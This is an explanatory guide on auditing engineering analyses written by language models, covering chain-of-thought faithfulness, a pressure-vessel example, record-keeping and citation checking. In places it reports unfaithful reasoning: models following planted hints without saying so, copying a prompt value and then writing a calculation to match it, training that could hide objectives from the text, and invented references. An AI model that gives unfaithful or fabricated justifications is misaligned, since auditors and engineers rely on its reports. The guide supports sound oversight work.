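# How to audit engineering analyses written by language models

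## What an audit of a model's justification has to establish

A large language model is a program that continues the text a user gives it, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Given an engineering question, it returns an answer and usually a stated justification, which may include a calculation, a clause of a design code or an assumption about how the plant operates. An audit examines this justification before anyone relies on the answer. The auditor may be a checking engineer, a regulator's reviewer or an outside assessor. The audit is difficult because the same process wrote both the answer and the justification, and that process is very good at producing text that reads well.

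### How a model produces an answer and its reasons

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it processes all the text so far, including the question, any attached documents and its own output. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The model generates the answer and the reasons by the same procedure. If the answer comes first, it is part of the input when the model writes the reasons, and the most likely continuation is whatever reasons normally accompany such an answer. If the reasons come first, each line becomes input for the lines after it, so the reasons can influence the answer, but whether they did in a given case is a separate question.

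Many current models write at length before they answer. This text is called the chain of thought, and the user may see all of it, a summary or nothing. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that it needs the third side, finds 13 cm by Pythagoras, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Splitting a problem into steps like this often makes the answer more accurate, and the steps also appear to show the reader how the model reached it.

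Models now draft engineering documents such as hazard analyses, design calculations, code-compliance checks and licensing documents, sometimes in large packages. In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) gave AI agents (models that use tools and edit files on their own) a written design task for an ammonia plant. The agents returned simulation files, piping and instrumentation diagrams, a layout, equipment datasheets, relief data and a HAZOP, which is a structured search for the ways a plant can depart from its design and cause harm. The design sessions cost 224 US dollars in model usage. Programs outside the model did the calculations, and each value carried a record of its origin. This guards against arithmetic errors, but the agents still choose the methods, inputs and assumptions. When Schweidtmann planted faults in the files, the automated checks found only those their rules covered. No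 independent engineer has reviewed the design.

Structural engineering has comparable systems. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) uses a group of cooperating models to design structures under a building code, and *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) uses such a group to estimate how likely a structure is to fail.

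### Right, supported, faithful

Judging an engineering analysis written by a language model involves three separate questions: whether the answer is correct, how good the analysis is, and whether the analysis produced the answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues, 2025), an early study, tested four models on more than 100 questions about production plants and product design. It asked each question several times and counted only the worst reply. A wrong reply scored 0, a partly correct one at the level of a junior engineer 0.5, and a full and accurate analysis at the level of a senior engineer 1. Newer models have overtaken all four, but the marking scheme is still typical. It gives a single mark for the answer and the quality of the analysis together, and that mark doesn't show whether the analysis produced the answer.

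An auditor has to ask three things separately.

- Is the output right? This is a question about the beam, the vessel or the plant, and an engineer can often settle it by an independent calculation without reading the model's reasons at all.
- Does the justification support the output? It does if the output follows from it and its premises are true and apply to the case. The words "apply to the case" matter, since a model can quote a formula perfectly and use it on the wrong geometry.
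- Is the justification faithful? It is if it names the factors that in fact determined the output and how they did so. This is a question about the model, and no amount of knowledge about beams will answer it.

Almost any combination of answers is possible. The exception is that a calculation cannot be both supported and wrong, because a conclusion that follows strictly from true and applicable premises must be right. Where the premises only make the conclusion probable, as when an engineer estimates a failure rate from the records of similar pumps, even a well-supported output may be wrong. The table illustrates the six remaining combinations with invented examples.

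| Output | Supported | Faithful | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | Yes | A model sizes a relief valve from the heat load of a fire, and a different heat load would have led to a different valve. |
| Right | Yes | No | A model takes a beam size from an earlier drawing in the prompt, then writes a sound bending calculation that arrives at the same size. |
| Right | No | Yes | A model sizes a pipe with a formula for laminar flow although the flow is turbulent. The next standard size up happens to be large enough. |
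| Right | No | No | A model passes a staircase that does comply, citing a clause about ramps. The word "approved" on the drawing had settled the matter. |
| Wrong | No | Yes | A model rules out overpressure because of a relief valve, as it states. A later revision of the plant removed the valve. |
| Wrong | No | No | A model rates a hazard as low because the user's message hoped for a low rating, and cites failure data for a different type of pump. |

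The beam calculation is correct, so an auditor who checks it line by line can reasonably accept the beam. But the calculation is a poor guide to what the model will do with the next beam. If the old drawing had shown an undersized section, the model might have chosen that section too, and written a load or a coefficient that made the numbers agree. The missing relief valve is easier to deal with in one respect, because the justification shows why the hazard rating is wrong. An engineer who corrects the premise can expect the rating to change.

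### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

A justification in any row of the table, including the last, might also be plausible, meaning that it looks convincing to a reader.

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes from research on explaining the predictions of text-processing models, and its standard statement predates the practice of having models write out their reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They credit the definitions to earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter, and trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper. They complained that many researchers confused the two properties, or measured one and reported the other.

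Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a system that has a separate component for writing explanations, trained on explanations that people wrote. The component learns to produce what people would say, which may not match how the system reached its prediction. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, the judge could take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will act on it.

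Under their guidelines, people should not try to judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. A senior engineer who finds a calculation convincing has therefore assessed only its plausibility. Checking the calculation against the code and the specification can establish support, which is much more useful than plausibility but is still not faithfulness.

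The other guideline is that an explanation's usefulness shouldn't be taken as evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting input words. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation. Yet the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answers. Similarly, a design office that caught more errors after it began asking models for justifications would know that the justifications help, but not whether they are faithful.

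Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses information, which means it is always possible to find an input on which the two diverge. They proposed asking instead how faithful the explanations are for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs. This suits an auditor, who needs to know how faithful the explanations are for certain kinds of shell calculations or relief cases, rather than for the model in general.

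A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), took a stricter position and called the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. Researchers still use the distinction but have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on stand-in measures. These measures rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary by task or model.

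### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as a correct, simplified causal model of the computation behind the output. It may leave out most of the detail, as long as it keeps what mattered. They set four conditions for faithfulness, which an auditor can check one at a time.

An audit has to establish that each step of the reasoning is causally relevant to the answer. If an auditor replaces a step with its negation and the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant and does not belong in the explanation.

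Causal dependence requires that the conclusion result from the stated reasoning. If the prompt for the earlier triangle problem also includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy the 32 into its last step and conclude that the perimeter is 32 cm without mentioning the added line. The text still looks like a derivation, but the model took the result from the prompt.

To be complete, the reasoning must disclose every critical cause of the conclusion. Barez and colleagues do not interpret this strictly, since they hold that a chain of thought can be informative without matching the internal computation item by item.

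Soundness requires the reasoning to meet the standards of its field, such as logical correctness or agreement with legal constraints. The paper is not quite consistent about whether soundness is necessary. It describes soundness as "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but shortly afterwards calls the four conditions jointly necessary. The first position works better for an audit. A model that uses a laminar-flow formula on turbulent flow, and reports that it did so, has faithfully described a bad calculation. The error belongs under support, which requires more than soundness because correct logic can start from a false premise.

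Justifications can fail these conditions in ways that a careful reader can catch. For example, a model may write 16 for the hypotenuse, then use the correct value of 13 a few lines later without noting the change, so the answer is right but doesn't follow from the written steps. Other failures don't show in the text. In experiments with planted hints, models have followed the hints but seldom mentioned them. Studies of model internals have also found one model adding two numbers partly by a kind of lookup, though it described carrying digits.

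Barez and colleagues offer a reason to expect such gaps. A model computes along many paths at once, whereas text is sequential. Asked for the square root of 144, a model may recall that 12 times 12 is 144, run something like a calculation, and match the question to similar ones, all at the same time. The written explanation describes only one of these paths, so if the step describing it is deleted, the model may still reach 12 through the others. As they acknowledge, much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models and may not fully apply to the largest.

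Some researchers object that a good explanation for a correct answer is valuable even if the model reached the answer another way. For example, a doctor can use a textbook argument to verify a diagnosis that the model actually copied from a similar case. This objection is especially strong in engineering, where a checker verifies a human designer's formula without asking the designer to prove that they thought of it before the answer.

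Barez and colleagues reply that an unfaithful explanation can hide systematic errors, and that the comparison with people is misleading for three reasons. Others can check a professional's account against documents and licences. Training can teach a model, by design or by accident, to keep its objectives out of the text. Researchers can also inspect a model's internal workings, but not a colleague's. The point about documents is the weakest for engineering, because a reviewer can check a model's output against documents just as well.

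Whether an audit must establish that a justification is faithful, or only that it supports the conclusion, depends on how the auditor uses the justification. Support is enough to accept a single output if the checks cover every premise. Faithfulness becomes necessary when anyone relies on the justification beyond the lines they have checked. They do this when they check only a sample of hundreds of calculations, use the model again on similar vessels, or assume that the justification would include any unusual load that affected the answer.

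Another objection is that on difficult problems the chain of thought is part of the computation, because the model cannot reach the answer without writing down intermediate results. Barez and colleagues grant that this may be true of some tasks and conclude that faithfulness needs to be assessed task by task. This exception probably doesn't cover much routine design work. Calculating a shell thickness from a single formula is easy for a current model, which may well not need the written steps, so a tidy derivation ahead of the answer is only weak evidence that the model used it to reach the answer.

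### How often researchers take the chain of thought at its word

Barez and colleagues surveyed 1,000 papers from a preprint server to see how far other researchers rely on chains of thought as explanations. The papers dated from April 2024 to June 2025, were at least eight pages long, and mentioned the chain of thought in their abstracts. The survey sorted them into five levels. Papers at the lowest level did not claim that the chain of thought explains the model, and those at the second used such language only as framing. Papers at the third level (15.2%) presented the reasoning to readers as an explanation but built nothing on it. At the fourth level (18.6%), part of the method depended on the reasoning being a true account, as when researchers diagnosed a model's errors by reading it. Papers at the top level (3.1%) relied on it for safety or deployment. The central claims of the papers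 in the top two levels, 21.7% of the total, would fail if the chain of thought were unfaithful.

The language model GPT-4o sorted the papers using excerpts of up to 12,000 characters per paper. These included the abstract, parts of the introduction and conclusion, any section on limitations, and the text around listed words such as "interpretability" or "transparency". Its instructions were to identify which of the paper's claims would become false if someone proved that chains of thought do not reflect the model's computation. Papers with none of the listed words automatically went to the lowest level.

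The researchers then labelled 100 randomly chosen papers by hand, without seeing the model's labels. Their labels were within one level of the model's on 80% of the papers, and they reported a false-positive rate of 14.3%. GPT-4o had placed ten papers in the top two levels that the human reader judged did not belong there. If the sample resembled the whole, only about 22 of its papers carried those labels, so the human reader rejected nearly half of them. The appendix does not count errors in the other direction, which would offset some of these. The gap also comes partly from how reliance is defined. Most of the disagreements concerned papers that use the chain of thought inside a method, for example as a reward signal in training, without claiming that it explains anything, and GPT-4o's instructions list rewarding individual reasoning steps as an example of reliance. The 21.7% figure is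 best treated as a rough estimate that is more likely too high than too low.

The shares were higher in fields where errors have serious consequences: 14 of 35 medical papers, 14 of 37 on autonomous robots and 3 of 13 on law and finance. The researchers added further automated and manual checks in these fields. The groups are small, and the survey gives no rate for engineering design because it had no category of its own.

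### A pressure-vessel calculation as an example

The following invented case serves as the example throughout. An engineer asks a language model what plate thickness to use for the cylindrical shell of a pressure vessel. The internal pressure P is 2 MPa, the inside radius R is 500 mm and the allowable stress S of the steel is 138 MPa. The specification requires spot radiography, which is X-ray examination of selected lengths of the welds. The engineer also attaches an old drawing that shows 8 mm plate. The example ignores corrosion allowance and plate tolerance, which a real design must add to the calculated thickness.

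The model recommends 8 mm. As its justification it cites paragraph UG-27 of Section VIII, Division 1 of the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes. It takes a joint efficiency E of 1.0 and writes:

t = PR / (SE − 0.6P) = (2 × 500) / (138 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 2) = 7.31 mm

The formula is genuine. *Pressure Vessels* (Livingston and Scavuzzo, 2000) gives it for cylindrical shells, with t as the minimum required thickness and E as a factor that reduces the allowable stress because of the welds. Division 1 uses "design by rule", in which the designer determines the loads, picks the prescribed equation and looks up the allowable stress, without a detailed stress analysis. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) compares that edition with the 2007 edition and describes the same approach in both. The rules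 set the wall thickness that keeps the basic hoop stress (the stress around the circumference) below the allowable value.

The equation can be derived by imagining the cylinder cut in half along its length. For every millimetre of length, the pressure pushes the halves apart with a force of 2RP, and two strips of wall, each of thickness t, hold them together. The hoop stress is therefore PR/t. Setting it equal to SE gives t = PR/(SE), which is 7.25 mm with the model's values. The 0.6P term corrects for the thickness of the wall and adds about 0.06 mm. In a thin cylinder, the stress along the axis is only half the hoop stress, so the lengthwise seams usually determine the required thickness, although Engineers Edge's *Pressure Vessel Pipe Shell Design Tool* includes a reminder to check the circumferential seams as well.

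UG-27 also limits where the formula applies. Power Engineering 101's *ASME Section VIII-1 Pressure Vessel Calculations* (2025) quotes the limits as a thickness of no more than half the inside radius, or a P of no more than 0.385SE. Engineers Edge gives the same limits. Here half the radius is 250 mm and, with the model's values, 0.385SE is 53.1 MPa, so the vessel is well within both. CIS's *Internal pressure design calculation of cylinders*, an online tool from an inspection company, lists the UG-27 formula as one of four that the 2021 edition offers for cylinders, and restricts it to thin walls. The four formulas give slightly different results, and the user can choose between them.

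So the model has used a real formula on a shape that the formula covers. The auditor still has to establish whether 8 mm is enough for this vessel, and whether every value and reference in the justification is true and applies here. Because the prompt already contained the 8 mm figure, the auditor also has to find out whether the calculation or the drawing determined the answer.

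## Record the analysis so that it can be checked

An auditor who receives only the vessel calculation can check the arithmetic but cannot tell what information the model was given. The old drawing with the 8 mm plate, for example, appears nowhere in the justification. Whoever runs the model has to save the inputs, outputs and run conditions at the time, because some of them cannot be recovered later.

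### What to keep

| Item | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including instructions added by software | The wording can steer the answer. A remark that the client hopes for thin plate could matter as much as the design data. |
| Attached files, with revision numbers | Without a revision number, nobody can tell whether the 8 mm drawing was current. |
| Retrieved passages | In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches passages from a document store for the model to write from. The store may change later, and the model may have received only half a clause. |
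| Model name and version | Tests on one version may not hold for another. |
| Settings | These include the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and the amount of reasoning the user asks for. |
| Tool calls and their results | They show whether a program calculated the 7.31 mm or the model simply wrote it. |
| Chain of thought, or a summary of it | It may mention the drawing even though the justification does not. |
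| Human edits | If an engineer corrects a value before filing the calculation, an auditor may credit the model with the correction. |

A design office needs its own copy of everything in the table, because vendors keep only some of this information, and only for a short time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared vendors' documentation as of May 2026. By default, OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and Google kept them for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model, while a pressure vessel may stay in service for decades. The vendors also offer logs of the documents a model retrieved and cited, but the model writes the citations itself, and the logs aren't tamper-evident.

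### Why a rerun cannot replace the record

Running a saved prompt again may not reproduce the original analysis, because a model picks each token partly by chance. Setting the temperature to zero does not always prevent the answer from changing.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured how much a hazard analysis varied between runs. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for control actions that could be unsafe, such as a brake command that comes too late. They ran the same analysis three times at temperature zero, changing only the seed, a number that fixes the random choices if the vendor supports it. Claude Sonnet 4, whose vendor ignores the seed, listed 253 unsafe control actions on average, with a standard deviation of about 17. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 128 every time. Both are older models, and an office would have to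 measure the variation for the model it uses.

Tetteh and colleagues point out that a vendor may also alter the hosted model behind a name, or an intermediary may send the request to a different server, without telling the customer. When a vendor retires a model, no rerun is possible. Even if a rerun returned 8 mm with the same derivation, the auditor would not know which passages the first run had retrieved or what an engineer had changed afterwards.

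### What vendors show of the chain of thought

Customers of the main vendors usually get either a summary of the chain of thought or nothing.

According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide, no setting returns the raw text of a model's reasoning. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return no readable reasoning by default. A customer can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. The full reasoning comes back only in encrypted form, which the customer can store and send back but not read. Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer may lead to a refusal.

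OpenAI doesn't return the reasoning text of its hosted models either, though it reports how many tokens the reasoning took. Customers can request summaries, and Vercel, which gives developers access to many vendors' models, documents how to do this for GPT-6 Astra. Summaries are sometimes missing, however. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, the company acknowledged that the older o3 model sometimes left them out, particularly when the request included tools. Another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, describes empty summaries from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under one setting. An office that relies on summaries should check that each run has produced one.

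Google's *Gemini thinking* explains, using Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example, that Google's models also return only the final output by default and that the customer can turn on summaries of the model's reasoning. Each reasoning step comes with an encrypted signature, but Google warns that the summary may be empty.

Some models that customers can download and run themselves provide the full text of their reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to process this text for the company's downloadable models. An office that keeps a copy of such a model can also continue using it after its developer retires it.

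These arrangements change, so it is worth saving a dated copy of the vendor's page with each analysis. At the time of Anthropic's earlier guide, *extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, and users of Claude 4 models could ask the sales team for access. Ansari reports that Anthropic returns the raw text on request, but the company's current guide contradicts this.

Developers have reasons for withholding the text. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, mention that competitors could train their own models on it, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They want qualified outsiders to have access, since nobody can reproduce a developer's test scores for the chain of thought without the text. Several developers have given raw chains of thought to METR, a non-profit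 that evaluates AI models, under agreed terms, but a firm checking pressure vessels is unlikely to get the same access.

An auditor who has only a summary of the model's reasoning loses the exact wording, the abandoned attempts and possibly the one line that mattered. For example, the model might have written that the drawing shows 8 mm and that the calculation ought to agree with it, while the summary might mention only that the model applied UG-27. If the summary does mention the drawing, that is some evidence that the reasoning did too, although the summarising model could have made a mistake, but the lack of a mention tells the auditor very little. The auditor also can't change one step of the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, because that requires the original steps. The token count is still worth recording because it indicates how much text the summary replaces.

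### Break the analysis into claims

Once the record is complete, the auditor can divide the justification into claims. A claim is a single statement that someone can check separately, such as a value, a clause reference or an inference. Each claim should be supported by a source, an assumption or an earlier claim. The vessel calculation has seven claims.

| No. | Claim | Rests on | Open question |
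|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The internal pressure is 2 MPa. | Source: the engineer's prompt | Which revision of the specification gives this value? |
| 2 | The inside radius is 500 mm. | Source: the engineer's prompt | Does the old drawing show the same radius? |
| 3 | The allowable stress is 138 MPa. | Source: the engineer's prompt | For which steel, and at what temperature? |
| 4 | The formula t = PR / (SE − 0.6P) gives the minimum thickness of this shell. | Source: paragraph UG-27 | Which edition of the code applies? |
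| 5 | The joint efficiency is 1.0. | Assumption: the model gives no source | Is this consistent with spot radiography? |
| 6 | The required thickness is 7.31 mm. | Claims 1 to 5 | Is the arithmetic right? |
| 7 | The shell should be 8 mm plate. | Claim 6 and an unstated assumption | Why 8 mm? |

The last row records a step that is easy to overlook in the original text. The calculation ends at 7.31 mm, but the model recommends 8 mm without explaining why. It may have rounded up to a standard plate size or copied the value from the drawing. The drawing has no row because the model never cited it. It stays in the record as an input that no claim uses, which is a good reason to test its influence later.

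The links also limit the work when something changes. If claim 5 is wrong, the auditor has to recheck claims 6 and 7 but not the first four. At this stage the auditor only records the links, and then opens UG-27 in the next step to confirm what it contains. Some formats let a program check the inferences, but a spreadsheet is enough for seven claims. A model can draft the table, as long as someone compares the draft with the original justification.

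### Tracing a larger analysis

A hazard analysis can have hundreds of such links. In STPA, engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of what controls what, look for unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios in which these could occur. Each control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or not long enough. A small system with 20 control actions could therefore have 80 unsafe control actions and, with four types of scenario for each, 320 scenarios.

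*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free, open-source software for keeping track of all this. Engineers define every loss, hazard, unsafe control action and scenario as a Python object with explicit links to the others. In a nuclear power plant example, the hazard "reactor shut down" links to the loss of electrical power generation. Because the analysis consists of ordinary code files, a version control system can record every change to it. Engineers can also attach safety responsibilities to components of the plant's software and have the program reject any component that has none.

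The software can ask a language model to propose entries and links. In a test on an aircraft braking system, GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the control actions and 49 of the scenarios as both correct and useful. The scenario figure is hard to take at face value, because the researchers had included hazards from unrelated systems in the prompt, and the raters accepted all 22 scenarios that linked to those hazards. One of these concerned a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. Raeisdanaei and colleagues call the study very small and note that the model may have seen the examples in training, since they come from a public handbook. The links are useful to an auditor because they show which hazard each scenario is meant to explain, but someone still has to judge whether the scenario belongs in the analysis.

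### Recording reasons at the time or reconstructing them later

A link to a source does not explain why an engineer chose a value. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (Ji, 2026) takes an example from the specification of SysML, a language for describing engineered systems. A vehicle must stop from 100 km/h within 10 m, and a comment adds that the road condition is poor. Ji asked Claude where the 10 m came from. Claude replied that the file did not justify the figure, and that stopping so quickly would take a deceleration of about 3.9 g, more than tyres can provide on any road. The answer was right, but the physics came from the model's training, and the file contained no reason for the figure that anyone could check.

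A useful entry, as Ji describes it, would give the derivation and source document for the stopping distance and mark the figure as an unverified design target. It would also define the scope of the road assumption and list the missing link to tyre friction as an open item assigned to a named team. AI-written text would be labelled and remain a proposal until a person had reviewed and accepted it.

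In Ji's view, the information that explains a decision usually exists when engineers make it, but it stays in meeting minutes and trade studies. Engineers then reconstruct the reasons when a certification review requires them. Ji regards this as the most persistent weakness in safety-critical systems engineering. This is a position paper with one worked example, so it doesn't measure how much better records are when engineers make them at the time, or what it takes to make them.

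Language models strengthen the argument for recording the reason for a choice when it is made, because they make it easy to reconstruct a reason later. If someone asks a model next year why the joint efficiency was 1.0, it will probably produce a fluent reason. That reason may support the design, but it is not evidence of why anyone chose the value, so the record should give the reason's date and author.

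### Hazards in the tool that keeps the record

All of this depends on software that records each run correctly. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that uses language models to perform STPA, then applied STPA to the tool itself. They treated the model, the automated checks, the export function and the engineer on call as controllers, and asked how each of their actions could be unsafe. The hazards they found included an unlogged model call, two documents attributed to different model versions, instructions that change between runs, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. Someone could also tamper with the system description to steer the analysis.

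The result was a set of 29 principles. Twenty-one govern what the model writes. For example, it must consider every control action, state its confidence, and mark each cited standard for verification. The other eight govern the software around it:

- log every model call;
- save a description of each run;
- record the exact model version;
- store fingerprints of the text instead of the text itself, unless the engineer chooses otherwise;
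- record which set of principles was in force;
- compare the outputs of several models by meaning, not by exact wording;
- hold back the final report until the automated checks have run;
- treat outside documents as data, never as instructions.

The paper presents all 29 as products of the hazard analysis, but it walks through the derivation only for these eight.

To test the principles, the researchers wrote 20 short requests designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, such as inventing a standard or skipping a type of unsafe action. They had not used these requests when writing the principles. They ran each request three times under five sets of instructions and scored the 300 responses from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe). The average score was 1.03 without any principles and 1.05 with a general list about being helpful, harmless and honest. The 21 writing principles raised the average to 1.85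 and the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%. Adding the other eight principles made no measurable difference.

The improvement is large, but the researchers wrote the requests, the principles and the scoring rules, and several categories of request match headings in the principles. The test therefore mostly shows that models follow specific instructions better than general ones. No practising safety engineers scored the responses. Each request was a single question, which cannot test logging or version control, so the experiment provides no evidence about the eight principles that matter most for an audit record.

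The paper tests those eight differently. Two strong models analysed the tool's design, and a keyword search found all eight principles in their output. However, the prompt already contained the principles, and for some it included instructions to report the corresponding hazard. In a more informative run without the principles in the prompt, two weaker models mentioned between four and five of the eight on average, which suggests that an analyst could find many of these hazards independently.

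If an office stores only the fingerprint of a prompt, an auditor may be unable to read the prompt later. The fingerprint is a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. An auditor can use it to confirm that a saved prompt is the one the model received, but nobody can recover an unsaved prompt from it. Tetteh and colleagues made their tool store only fingerprints by default to avoid keeping sensitive data. The tool can also store the full text, but an office needs to switch that option on before the first run unless it saves the text elsewhere.

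## Check the sources the model cites

In the record of the vessel calculation, the formula rests on paragraph UG-27, and the joint efficiency of 1.0 rests on no source at all. The auditor now opens the documents behind the claims and asks five questions about each one:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it the right edition?
3. Does the cited place say what the model claims?
4. Does it apply to this case?
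5. Did the output use it?

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because if a clause doesn't exist, nobody needs to check whether it applies. The first four questions are about support, and an engineer can answer them from the documents alone. The last is about faithfulness and requires tests on the model.

| Question | Answer for the vessel |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes. UG-27 is a paragraph of Section VIII, Division 1. |
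| Is it the right edition? | Unknown. The model named no edition, so the auditor has to find out which one the specification requires. |
| Does it say what the model claims? | It gives the formula. It does not give the value of 1.0 for E. |
| Does it apply? | The formula does, because the shell is a thin cylinder under internal pressure. The value of 1.0 does not, because it requires full radiography and the specification provides only spot radiography. |
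| Did the output use it? | Unknown until someone tests the model. |

The mistake is in the claim without a citation. Designers take E, the joint efficiency, from UW-12, where it depends on the type of joint and the extent of radiography. A lower E means a thicker shell, so someone has to recalculate the 7.31 mm thickness. A checker who followed only the model's citation would find the formula in UG-27 and miss the mistake. An auditor therefore has to look for claims that need a source and lack one, as well as check the sources the model gives.

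### Existence and edition

Language models sometimes invent references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often this happens with web addresses. The researchers tried to open each address that the models cited. When one failed, they searched for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and counted the address as invented if they found none. Across ten models and research agents, between 5% and 18% of addresses failed to open, and 3% to 13% were apparently invented. The researchers call these rates lower bounds, but gaps in the archive inflate the count of invented addresses, because it includes any real page that no longer opens and was never archived.

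The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025. The problem is fairly easy to reduce. When Rao and colleagues gave three of the models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits.

A clause number has no link to test, so someone has to look it up. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* advises engineers to ask the model for section, clause and equation numbers, keep a copy of the code at hand, and check that the equations are in it. It warns that models often produce equations that do not exist. The guidance includes sample output from 2025, and newer models may do this less, but looking up an equation takes little time. The Institution also suggests giving the model an explicit list of standards to use, which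 helps it use the right edition.

Models can also attribute a real provision to the wrong document. *AECBench* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on Chinese building codes and related engineering tasks. When given an exact excerpt from a code and four possible sources, the models picked the right one between 64% and 87% of the time.

Relevant documents can disagree. While preparing the questions, an expert reviewer noticed that a Chinese earthquake law could be read as counting universities as schools, whereas a classification standard limits the category to institutions below university level. The choice affects how strict the seismic design has to be. A model could cite either document accurately and still give the wrong answer for a particular project, so the auditor needs to know which documents govern that project.

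For the vessel, the auditor should take the formula, the joint efficiency and the allowable stress from the editions named in the specification, because individual values can change between editions even when the general approach does not.

### Whether the cited place supports the claim

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports a specific claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research a set of 130 questions and write cited reports. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. For the eleven leading commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

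The researchers call this last measure factual accuracy, which is slightly misleading. A claim failed if the source contradicted it, did not contain it or left the matter uncertain, so some failed claims may be true. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. A language model judged the claims. People reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements to calibrate it, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with it. Newer models have replaced the ones tested.

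More searching made the models' claims less accurate. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, such as web searches, 79% of its claims passed the factual check, but with 150 calls only 17% did. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 80% to 58%. An engineer who already knows which clauses matter may therefore get more reliable references by giving those clauses to the model than by letting it search widely.

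### Checking citations automatically

Software can do a similar check on a long document. It splits the text into claims, often one per sentence, and sets aside those that need no source. It then fetches each cited passage and uses a language model or a smaller classifier to test whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim.

The results give two scores. According to *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a 2023 benchmark called ALCE established them as measures for individual statements.

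- Citation precision is the number of citations that support their claim, divided by the number of citations.
- Citation recall is the number of claims that their citations fully support, divided by the number of claims that need a source.

Suppose the model had given sources for all five claims behind the vessel's thickness:

| Claim | Cited source | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure is 2 MPa | Specification | Yes |
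| Inside radius is 500 mm | Specification | Yes |
| Allowable stress is 138 MPa | Stress table in the code | Yes |
| Allowable stress is 138 MPa | Old drawing | No |
| The formula gives the minimum thickness | UG-27 | Yes |
| Joint efficiency is 1.0 | UG-27 | No |

Four of the six citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. Four of the five claims have support, so recall is 80%. If the model left out the two bad citations, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 80%. Both scores weight every claim equally, so neither would show that the unsupported claim is the one that undermines the thickness.

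Published scores with the same name may not be comparable. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a citation counts towards precision if the passage supports some key points of the claim. Under that rule, UG-27 might pass as a source for the joint efficiency because its formula includes E. *ProvenAI* (2026) compares only the titles of the cited and expected documents, so a reference to the wrong paragraph of the right code would receive full credit.

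The checker also needs the right text to compare with. Many AI research systems pass information through several agents, with one searching, another taking notes and another writing the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested sentences from three such systems against the material each agent had received. The method first checks whether this material supports the sentence. If it does, the method removes the uncited parts of the material and tests again. Finally, it checks whether the sentence has its own citations and whether they cover everything the sentence relies on. A sentence can fail in four ways, and each calls for a different repair.

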